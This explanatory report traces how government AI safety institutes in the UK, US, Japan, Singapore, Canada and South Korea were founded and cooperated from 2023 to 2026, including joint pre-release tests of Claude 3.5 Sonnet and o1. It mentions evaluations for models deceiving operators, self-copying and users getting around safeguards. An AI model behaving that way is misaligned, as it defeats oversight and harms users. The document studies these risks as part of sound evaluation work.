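# The AI safety institute agreements that preceded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2023–2024

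## What was agreed at Bletchley Park in November 2023?

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory powers. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two around the time of the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Over the following year, Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea set up or announced institutes, and several pairs of governments agreed to work together on testing. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.

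On the closing day of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK announced partnerships with the new US AI safety institute and with Singapore. The same day, eleven governments backed a statement on how they meant to test AI models and share their findings. The two partnerships were the earliest of the bilateral agreements, five months before the best known one, the memorandum of understanding that the UK and the US signed on 1 April 2024.

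### Why governments wanted to run the tests

According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the early institutes in the UK, the US and Japan are all technical government bodies that focus almost entirely on the safety of advanced AI and have no power to regulate. Most of their work revolves around evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, or whether a user can bypass its safeguards through prompts. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body runs such evaluations before the developer releases the model.

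In its founding document for the UK institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government named four subjects for early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, such as skill in cybercrime or in chemical and biological science;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democratic institutions;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- loss of control, meaning a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

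The government said that these tests would not be pass/fail exams, and that the institute would neither declare any system "safe" nor be responsible for a company's decision to release one. The government also acknowledged that the tests might not find the limits of what a model can do.

Developers already tested their own models, so the government had to explain why it should test them as well. One complaint was that companies followed no common standard and nobody outside could verify their results. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which became the UK institute, warned of companies "marking their own homework" and called for a neutral third party. That party did not have to be a government, since ARC Evals, a non-profit, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt.

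The case for a state body rests on national security, because some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, added in a letter to a House of Lords committee that such tests "could have legal ramifications for private actors" (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). She also argued that governments could not write effective rules for AI until they understood it better, and that running their own tests was a way to learn.

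### From taskforce to institute in the UK

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in March 2023 for a different purpose. Foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are large models that learn from huge volumes of data and can then do many kinds of task. On 24 April the government gave the Taskforce £100 million for infrastructure and public procurement. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, set out largely economic aims: "sovereign" national capability, wide adoption of the technology, and better public services. The plans included safety from the start, but mostly as a condition of public trust and as a field in which the UK could lead.

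When Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, became the Taskforce's chair in June, he found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. ("Frontier" here means general-purpose models at or beyond the most advanced capabilities of their time.) Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce reported a research team with more than 50 years of combined experience and promises of deep model access from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and ministers told the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. By 30 October, the team's combined experience had reached 150 years and the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, according to Hogarth (2023). Combined experience is an odd measure because a few senior recruits can raise it substantially, but Hogarth treated it as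 the team's main indicator.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October and launched it on 2 November. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Taskforce's researchers became the core of the staff. The institute kept the research and testing, while two other parts of the Taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, remained in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as policy work.

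### The US institute

The United States announced its institute a day before the UK launch, during Vice President Kamala Harris's visit to Britain for the summit and two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and standards. The White House wanted the institute to put into practice NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use or build AI. To do this, the institute would write guidelines and benchmarks and conduct evaluations, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It would also write technical guidance for regulators on topics such as watermarking and algorithmic discrimination.

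A day later NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and civil society groups to join a consortium around the institute and contribute expertise, models, data or facilities. The UK had no equivalent consortium when its institute launched. It planned to hire researchers into government to do much of the testing, with outside partners helping to build the tests.

The two institutes had comparable powers. The UK government said its institute was "not a regulator", and the US institute wrote guidance for other agencies to use in their own rules. Both could see a model before release only if its developer agreed. Neither had a statutory basis, even a year later. In October 2024 the UK minister Feryal Clark said the government intended to put its institute on a statutory footing (Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*). That month Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies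 asking Congress to authorise the US institute, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The UK was well ahead of the US in staffing. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The team had passed 30 by May. The US institute had no leaders until 7 February 2024, when the Commerce Department named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Araujo and colleagues put its staff at around a dozen in October 2024.

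The US institute also began without its own funding. A group of senators asked for $10 million in January 2024, and in February VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger* still described the funding source as unclear. Congress then included the money in its fiscal 2024 spending bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* gives the sum as $10 million, while Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer described it as "up to $10 million".

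Published figures for the UK budget conflict. Araujo and colleagues give £100 million until 2030, citing the Brussels think tank CFG. CSIS reported about £50 million ($65 million) a year, citing its own unnamed sources. According to the UK government's founding document for the institute, the £100 million was the initial investment in the Taskforce. The government also promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, but did not state the yearly sum. If CSIS is right, the total to 2030 would be roughly £250 million to £300 million. The figure of £100 million until 2030 probably combines the Taskforce's initial investment with the end date of the later promise. The institute's own later figure, £66 million per financial year, also fits the CSIS estimate better. On either estimate, the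 UK had more to spend than the US institute, whose host agency had far more staff and a much longer history.

In 2025, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the US renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The Safety Testing statement

On the afternoon of 2 November, a smaller group from the summit met to discuss testing. The UK, as chair, published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023). Eleven governments took part, counting the European Union as one: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had signed the summit's broader Bletchley Declaration on AI risk but is not on this list. The document is a non-binding chair's statement of what participants recognised and planned, though writers often call the participants signatories.

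Ten companies appear after the governments: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth later spoke of nine companies, presumably because Google owns Google DeepMind.

The participants agreed that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after release. Developers remain responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that external evaluations take place, especially for models that might threaten national security, endanger the population or cause significant harm to society.

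Under the statement, each government handles the evaluation of frontier models that companies develop within its own country, under its own laws, and works with other governments "with aligned interests" where appropriate. It then plans to share the outcomes with other countries where the model will be deployed, if it can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". American companies build most frontier models, so for most of the eleven governments, receiving these outcomes mattered more than evaluating models at home. A government with no frontier developer in its country would learn about a model's dangers mainly from the US or UK government, and it had good reason to seek a closer arrangement with one of them.

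The governments also planned to develop best practices together, explore exchanges of skills and secondments (loans of staff from one body to another), arrange research collaboration, and work towards shared testing methods, with shared standards to come "in due course". Participants hoped to extend the cooperation to more countries and to help developing countries build testing capabilities. The UK offered as its contribution its new institute, whose first milestone was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

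How much the companies conceded is open to argument. In Hogarth's account, they "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", and by February 2024 the UK institute had begun doing so. In the looser November statement, the companies recognised the importance of collaborating with governments on testing and acknowledged that tests should happen before and after deployment. They did not commit to handing over any particular model, and the statement set no terms for how long before release a government would see a model, how thoroughly it could test the model, or what would happen if it found something alarming. The UK institute's access depended on separate pledges that companies had made to the Taskforce, and the institute's founding document said only that the government would "seek" the same access for it.

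### The two partnerships of 2 November

The UK announced its two partnerships in the press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The details come from statements in the release by the partner governments' ministers.

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the US and UK institutes would work "in lockstep". She described their coordination as the start of a wider effort to develop safety standards, build capacity for testing advanced models, and expand information-sharing, research collaboration and policy alignment. *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), published by the U.S. Department of Commerce a day earlier, had already named the UK as one of the "ally and partner nations" whose institutes the American one would work with. These promises were broad, and the US institute was then a day old and had no director.

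Singapore made a narrower commitment. Josephine Teo, the minister for communications and information, said that Singapore and the UK had agreed to build capabilities and tools for evaluating frontier models. The aim was to develop a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. Singapore did not yet have a safety institute, so the UK institute would work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that promotes and regulates Singapore's digital and media industries. The partnership built on memoranda about emerging technologies and data cooperation that the two countries had signed earlier in 2023.

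Neither minister mentioned money, a timetable or a particular model to test. But bilateral cooperation on AI testing began with this announcement, five months before the UK and the US signed their memorandum.

Other governments at the summit committed to less. Canada and Japan welcomed the UK institute and looked forward to working with it, but did not name a partner body or a task. The German government said it was "interestedly taking notice" of the institute's founding and would explore possible cooperation.

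## What did the UK and US sign in April 2024, and what came of it?

On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, for the UK, and Gina Raimondo, for the US, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. Such a memorandum states in writing what two governments intend to do together and is normally not legally binding. Five months earlier, Raimondo had promised that the two countries' new institutes would work "in lockstep". The memorandum listed activities to carry out that promise, and the partnership took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

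The UK government published a short note the next day, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), which "summarises key elements" of the memorandum. Donelan repeated most of these points two weeks later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). None of these official accounts includes the full text, and the two governments may never have published it.

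### The clauses

In the summary, the institutes intend to develop an "interoperable programme of work", meaning roughly that each should be able to use the other's methods and results. Specifically, they intend to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes;
- perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model;
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety;
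- explore exchanges of personnel;
- share information about all of their work, within the limits of "national laws and regulations, and contracts".

The two governments also "remain committed" to developing similar collaborations with other countries and intend to work with them on international standards for safety testing.

By convention, governments write "shall" in treaties and "intend to" or "will" in documents not meant to be binding. If either institute had dropped one of these activities, it would have embarrassed its government and annoyed its partner, who would have had no legal remedy. The summary contains no deadline, budget or staff numbers, and its only countable promise is the joint test. The clause on personnel is weaker still, since the institutes could "explore" exchanges without making any.

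The UK institute described the agreement more ambitiously on its own website. According to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, the two bodies would "share model access and enable expert talent transfers". ("AISI" is short for "AI safety institute".) The official summary does not mention sharing model access, and neither institute could have promised it without the agreement of the companies that own the models.

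The same problem explains why the clause on information mentions contracts. A company that gives an institute access to an unreleased model can set terms on who may see the results. If its contract with the UK institute forbids sharing them, the memorandum does not override the contract, and the US institute does not get the results. Without this exception, a developer might refuse access altogether to keep its secrets from automatically going to a second government. But the exception applies to alarming results as much as to routine ones. National laws, such as those on classified information, can restrict sharing in the same way.

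### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024

The institutes used the information clause within three months. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the UK institute tested a near-final version of the model before its release on 20 June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute under the memorandum. The regulatory news service MLex called the move "rare" in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*.

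Anthropic's safety policy did not require a full evaluation of this model, because the increase in computing power over its predecessors was too small. The company ran a range of safety tests anyway and let the UK institute run its own.

The transfer was valuable to the US institute because the institute was still small and had not yet signed an access agreement with Anthropic. Through the memorandum, it received findings about a model it probably could not have tested itself before release. How much it learned is unclear, because Anthropic described its own tests and their outcome in the addendum but did not say what the UK institute had tested, for how long, or what it had found.

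In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the first of their kind between the US government and industry. The agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. Because the UK and US institutes could now both obtain models directly, they could test the same model at the same time.

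### The two joint tests before release

The institutes did this twice in late 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. Each time, they had access for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before the release. They published the results 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

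The table draws on NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and on the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). Figures in brackets are for the best comparison model.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Domains | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
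| Comparison models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |
| US institute: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK institute: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| UK institute: software engineering tasks | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, using software tools over a series of steps. The evaluators' program sent the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model proposed an action, and the program carried it out in an isolated virtual environment and returned the result. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks, checked the results for faults that might make the model look weaker than it was, and fixed those faults before running the full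 set.

Each institute ran its own tests. The US institute took its cyber challenges from public hacking competitions. The UK institute used 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 privately developed. The private ones were less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. In biology, the US institute gave the models multiple-choice questions about practical research. The upgraded Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts on these, but it sometimes outperformed them when given bioinformatics tools. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology findings for either model. It may still have shared them with the US institute, since the memorandum covers far more than the two governments make public.

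Both institutes also tested whether users could get around the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards, and found that they often could. NIST noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems. The published results for o1 include no safeguard tests.

Neither model stood out as far more dangerous than those already on the market. The clearest advance was in cyber tests, where o1 solved three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved. On most other tasks o1 performed about as well as they did, and on the UK institute's software engineering tasks it did much worse. These results may understate o1's abilities, because the institutes tested an early version that had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They adapted their software to compensate, but warned that a better optimised version might score higher. The early version also lacked some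 of the protections planned for the public release.

Small differences in the table mean little, and scores from one test don't reliably predict scores on the other. In the November results for the UK's apprentice-level tasks, the highest published score was 36%. A month later one of the comparison models scored 46%, although all of them had also been tested in November. Changes to the institutes' software are a likely reason. The published record of o1 also contains an error, since the technical report gives its score on these tasks as 46% and NIST's summary gives it as 36%. NIST may have mistakenly copied the 36% from Sonnet's November result.

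In the technical report on the upgraded Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the findings as a judgement on whether a model is safe or fit for release.

### How much of it was joint?

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word "joint" in quotation marks and described the work as "parallel" testing. That is a fair description of how the tests were run, since the institutes used different tasks and neither repeated the other's measurements. But they cooperated on the methods and on interpreting the findings, and they shared some software. For the o1 test, the US institute modified its public set of cyber challenges to work with agents based on Inspect, the testing framework that the UK institute had made open source in April 2024. This is the most concrete evidence of a "shared approach to model evaluations". In November 2026,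 *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri) reported that several other national institutes and independent evaluators were using Inspect, including some in the US.

The institutes met their April 2024 promise of a joint test on a publicly accessible model by testing Llama 3.1 405B with Singapore before the end of the year. The Sonnet and o1 tests did not count towards that promise, because both models were unreleased when the institutes tested them. The promise was cautious, since governments can test a public model without special access, and the two tests of unreleased models were harder to arrange.

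The research clause produced less that outsiders can see. Between April 2024 and October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog named three pieces of joint work with its US partner, all of them evaluations of models. The two institutes may have worked together on research that the blog didn't cover, but there is little public sign of the wider programme of joint research that the memorandum describes.

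There is no public evidence that the institutes exchanged staff. Neither the UK institute's list of posts nor NIST's accounts of the joint tests mentions anyone moving between them, though a short or unannounced secondment is possible. The outside specialists who helped with the o1 test came from other parts of the US government. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with cyber evaluations, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Access to such experts was one of the main arguments for having governments run tests.

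The promise of similar partnerships led to results sooner, with the UK institute announcing one with Canada by 20 May 2024. In April, Donelan had told Parliament that the UK and US would also pursue wider cooperation at the Seoul summit in May.

### Testing by consent

The memorandum gave the institutes no new powers, so they still needed a developer's consent to test a model before release. A developer with a worrying model could decline, or could give the evaluators too little time to find the problem.

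The leading developers gave more access in 2024 than this objection might suggest. By February, the UK institute had begun testing models before their release. Anthropic provided two models between June and October, and OpenAI provided o1 before December. The institutes also published unflattering results. They reported that they could get around the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards, and that o1 did worse than an existing model at software engineering. Access continued after the first year. In September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* still described "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with both companies.

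The published results cover only companies that agreed to testing, so they don't show how often companies refused. Both models in the joint pre-release tests came from companies that had signed agreements with the US institute. The tests included no models from the other eight companies listed in the Safety Testing statement at Bletchley. The institutes wrote that more time and resources would have allowed firmer conclusions, and that users would probably find ways to get more out of the models than the evaluators had. Voluntary agreements were enough to make testing happen in 2024, but the companies largely controlled its scope.

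### The partnership after 2024

The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

The new names appear in a second memorandum, which the two governments signed on 18 September 2025 as part of a "Technology Prosperity Deal" covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House published the full text under a title beginning *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*. The two governments intend to advance the partnership between their institutes "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". The institutes are to work on best practices in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models,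 and exchange staff, which was still an aim 17 months after the first memorandum.

According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The refocusing is clearer in the text than the strengthening. The deal's AI section does not use the word "safety" or promise a joint test, and it places the institutes' work among plans to promote AI exports, build data centres and speed up adoption. The new memorandum is explicitly non-binding, commits neither side to spend money, and takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate trade deal. It leaves existing agreements between the two governments unaltered, so it did not cancel the memorandum of April 2024.

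Joint testing continued under the new names. In July 2026 the institutes evaluated the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings one week after the model's release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one shared set of results, whereas the 2024 reports had separate sections for each institute. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Unlike the models tested in 2024, Kimi K3 was already public when the institutes tested it.

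Two months later, the UK institute lost some of its early access to American models at the US government's request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld the model Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared new models with partners.

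The UK's access therefore depended on more than the companies' consent. The published summary of the 2024 memorandum does not bar either government from asking companies to withhold a model from the other. The US administration dropped its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. They argued that the UK institute could no longer take privileged access for granted and that guaranteeing it would require legislation.

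## How did Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea come to have institutes?

All four governments backed the Safety Testing statement at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and within thirteen months each had an AI safety institute. Japan, Canada and South Korea founded new bodies inside existing public organisations, while Singapore gave the role to a university research centre it already had.

| | Announced | Opened | Host | Budget |
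|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 21 December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024, in a centre dating from 2022 | Nanyang Technological University | About S$10 million a year |
| Canada | 7 April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) | C$50 million over five years |
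| South Korea | May 2024 | 27 November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | 10–20 billion won a year (provisional) |

At 2024 exchange rates, the annual budgets of the institutes in Singapore, Canada and South Korea are roughly $7 million to $15 million. That is in line with the $10 million or so that CSIS found typical of the network's members, and far below the UK institute's budget. Japan's figure is only about $2.5 million, but it comes from a single supplementary budget and may leave out staff paid by other public bodies.

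### Japan

Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced the Japanese institute at a meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council. According to later slides from Japan's Cabinet Office (2024), he did so because international concern about AI safety was growing and Japan needed a body to work with organisations abroad on evaluation methods and standards. The government first aimed to open the institute in January, according to Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024*, but it opened two weeks late.

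*Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, gives the institute's provisional duties as studying criteria and standards for safety evaluation, examining evaluation methods, and cooperating with institutes abroad. The ministry named the UK and US institutes as partners at the launch. The director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan and has kept an executive post there.

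Ten ministries and agencies set up Japan's institute (J-AISI) jointly with five public research and technology bodies. The Cabinet Office and the ministries decide policy, and the institute carries out the studies. By January 2025, it had about 30 people, some part-time, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The institute complained in the same report that having so many participating agencies made it hard to act quickly, and that limits on civil servants' terms of employment made it hard to recruit.

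In 2024, Japan's institute mostly produced guidance. In September it published one guide on what to look for in a safety evaluation and another on red-teaming. It also translated NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into Japanese and checked the wording with the US Commerce and State Departments, so that both countries would read the text the same way.

### The Japan–NIST crosswalk

The closest joint work with the Americans was a "crosswalk", a document that matches the contents of two sets of guidelines. In April 2024, two Japanese ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which are voluntary and cover companies that develop, provide or use AI. NIST's framework covers many of the same subjects in different words and a different order. The crosswalk lets a company that follows one see how much of the other it already covers.

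Japanese and American officials began the work in January 2024, before the Japanese institute existed. The first part, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, came out on 30 April and compares definitions. The second, NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, followed on 18 September and compares how the two documents treat 39 topics. For each, it lists the relevant passages and describes any notable difference.

One topic, "Adversarial", covers deliberate attacks on an AI system. The crosswalk matches three items in NIST's framework (Govern 4.1, Manage 4.1 and Measure 2.7) with two passages in the appendices to the Japanese guidelines. Both documents treat such attacks as a risk. NIST's framework also recommends red-teaming to manage it, which the crosswalk records as a difference. J-AISI, which published its red-teaming guide the same month, reported that it drew on the crosswalk for both of its September guides.

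The crosswalk records differences on only six of the 39 topics, but that overstates the agreement. NIST cautioned in a footnote that "no differences noted" means the comparison found no major conceptual difference, and smaller ones may remain. For example, the entry for "Secure and Resilient" has this label, although NIST observed in the first part that the Japanese guidelines do not clearly mention resilience.

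The exercise let companies compare the Japanese guidelines with other frameworks as well, including Singapore's AI Verify, because NIST had already produced crosswalks with them. It did not involve testing models.

### Japan's institute since 2024

Two years after the launch, the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan's AI safety institute, acknowledged that a shortage of staff and money had kept the institute from building its own evaluation tools or running its own evaluations. It had relied on partners and contractors instead. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, and the safety institute supplied it to other countries under its own name.

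In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for Japan's institute to grow from about 30 staff to 200, explicitly to match the UK. The government set aside ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget, more than twenty times the earlier sum, and the Cabinet Office planned for 60 staff within a year and 100 within three years. The institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025 on sharing evaluation methods and developing tools and benchmarks.

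The institute remains at IPA. In July 2026, it listed 12 participating ministries and agencies, two more than at its founding, and described its role as supporting public and private efforts to use AI safely (J-AISI, 2026).

### Singapore

In May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with $37 million in setup funding, according to Araujo and colleagues, who listed research as its activity.

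The designation was meant to shift the centre's work towards safety and evaluations. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues found too little public information to tell whether it had become a body like the UK institute, and called its current funding unclear. The figure of S$10 million a year would match the 2022 sum spread over five years, so the new title may have brought no new money.

The centre shares the work with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which the UK institute had agreed to work with in November 2023. CSIS counted Project Moonshot, a Singaporean toolkit for testing large language models, among the early products of the new institutes. In November 2024, Singapore held a red-teaming challenge on how models behave across languages and cultures. Japan was a major participant, with teams that included the National Institute of Informatics and the universities of Tokyo and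 Kyoto. Neither project depended on access to a company's unreleased model, and the red-teaming challenge dealt with a weakness that English-language tests can miss.

On 6 November 2024, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, and Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI safety. The agreement goes beyond their 2023 partnership on evaluation tools and covers four areas, according to MDDI's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024), published by Teo's ministry:

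- research on safer AI systems and on managing risk;
- international standards and protocols;
- exchange of knowledge between the two institutes;
- joint development of frameworks for testing AI systems throughout their life.

The memorandum also made the two institutes direct partners, which was impossible in 2023 because Singapore had no institute then. Its most useful addition is probably the plan for frameworks on information-sharing and intellectual property. Institutes that write test software together have to settle who owns it and who else may use it, and the 2023 announcement did not address this.

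Much of the rest of the memorandum formalised existing cooperation. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) acknowledged that it "captures the active exchanges" already taking place between the two sides. The ministry's summary includes no budget, timetable or named model. Both ministers linked the agreement to the international network, which launched two weeks later.

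Singapore's institute is still active. J-AISI's July 2026 overview lists Singapore among the network's ten members and shows an event the two institutes hosted together.

### Canada

On 7 April 2024, the Canadian government pledged C$50 million for an institute. It did not at first say how many years the money would cover, as CSIS noted, but later set the period at five years. The institute is part of ISED, the federal industry ministry, and works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). It opened on 12 November, eight days before the network's launch, so it had little time to produce its own work before then.

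By then Canada already had a partnership with the UK institute. Donelan and François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian industry minister, had agreed it on 20 May 2024, almost six months before the Canadian institute opened. ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* refers to the countries' "respective AI Safety Institutes" as if both existed. But the two governments also acknowledged that details of the Canadian one would follow "over the coming months" and that they would then give more detail on their cooperation. They promised to work towards a memorandum of understanding, whereas the UK and US had already signed one in April.

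The UK–Canada partnership went further on staff exchanges than the UK–US memorandum, which promised to "explore" them. Canada and the UK said they would put measures in place to make secondments easier, which the UK government announced as a "new secondments initiative" in *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). Canada did not yet have an institute that could send or host staff.

The promise on computing built on an earlier agreement. Advanced AI research requires large numbers of specialised chips, which public researchers often struggle to obtain. In January 2024, the UK and Canada had signed a memorandum, published by the UK government as *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024). They agreed to explore ways of giving researchers and industry affordable access to computing power, but the memorandum was expressly non-binding and carried no financial obligations. The May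 statement was more definite. The UK institute had priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's public computing facility for AI research, and would share its allocation with the Canadian institute for joint research only.

The third element was research on "systemic AI safety", which ISED defined as "the safeguarding of societal systems into which AI is being deployed". Most of the UK institute's tests examine a model on its own, while systemic research examines the setting in which it is used, such as whether a hospital or a bank could cope if many of its staff relied on the same faulty system. The UK and Canada intended to pursue this research with the US institute, although the US was not a party to the statement. The UK government's summary of the partnership does not mention the US and describes the work as a joint programme.

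Canada and the UK also expected their institutes to contribute to future international scientific reports on AI risk and planned to exchange information regularly on safety standards.

Some joint research followed, but on a different subject. In July 2025, the two institutes announced the Alignment Project, with partners from several countries and from industry. The fund, about ¥3 billion (£15 million) by the Cabinet Office's figures, pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control and in line with human values. Canada's institute was still part of the network in July 2026.

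### South Korea

South Korea announced its institute at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which it co-hosted with the UK. ETRI, a government-funded research organisation, hosts the institute. It was to have at least 30 staff, about as many as the Japanese institute had.

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Seongnam, south of Seoul, a week after the network's launch in San Francisco. The country was therefore a founding member of the network before it had a working institute, and the institute produced no work of its own in the period. In October, CSIS described it as still hiring and setting its priorities.

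The US has signed a memorandum with South Korea and another with Japan, both covering the development of industry standards. The Korean and Japanese institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants (Akinai 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*). The Korean side presented its policy research, model evaluations and red-teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

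### How closely did they follow the UK?

Araujo and colleagues proposed the best-known classification of the early institutes. Their "first wave" is the UK, US and Japanese institutes, which they considered heavily influenced by the British process that led to Bletchley. They called the Singaporean and Canadian bodies "potentially similar" and left South Korea's out of the seven they compared. This was partly because the Canadian and Korean institutes had not yet opened, so their absence from the first wave is weak evidence about how they were designed.

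Japan's place in the first wave is also open to question. Two of the group's defining features are a clear focus on advanced AI and technical work centred on evaluations. However, the Cabinet Office's March 2024 slides provisionally described the Japanese institute's scope as "not limited to" generative AI or large general-purpose models. Araujo and colleagues themselves noted that the institute had ruled out doing its own research and development and would probably use evaluations built by others. They described it as "downstream" of the UK and US, and expected that Canada's might be too.

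In its 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office grouped the countries differently. It put the UK and the US together as governments that build their own capacity to evaluate models. It put Singapore, Canada and South Korea in a second group, which relies on open-source tools and the research community to get safety measures into use. Japan would combine features of several approaches, with government and industry creating benchmarks together. These categories are broad, and the Cabinet Office wrote the plan to argue for a larger Japanese institute. But the categories describe the institutes' work in 2024 better than the "first wave" label does, because they separate the countries that tested unreleased models from those that did not.

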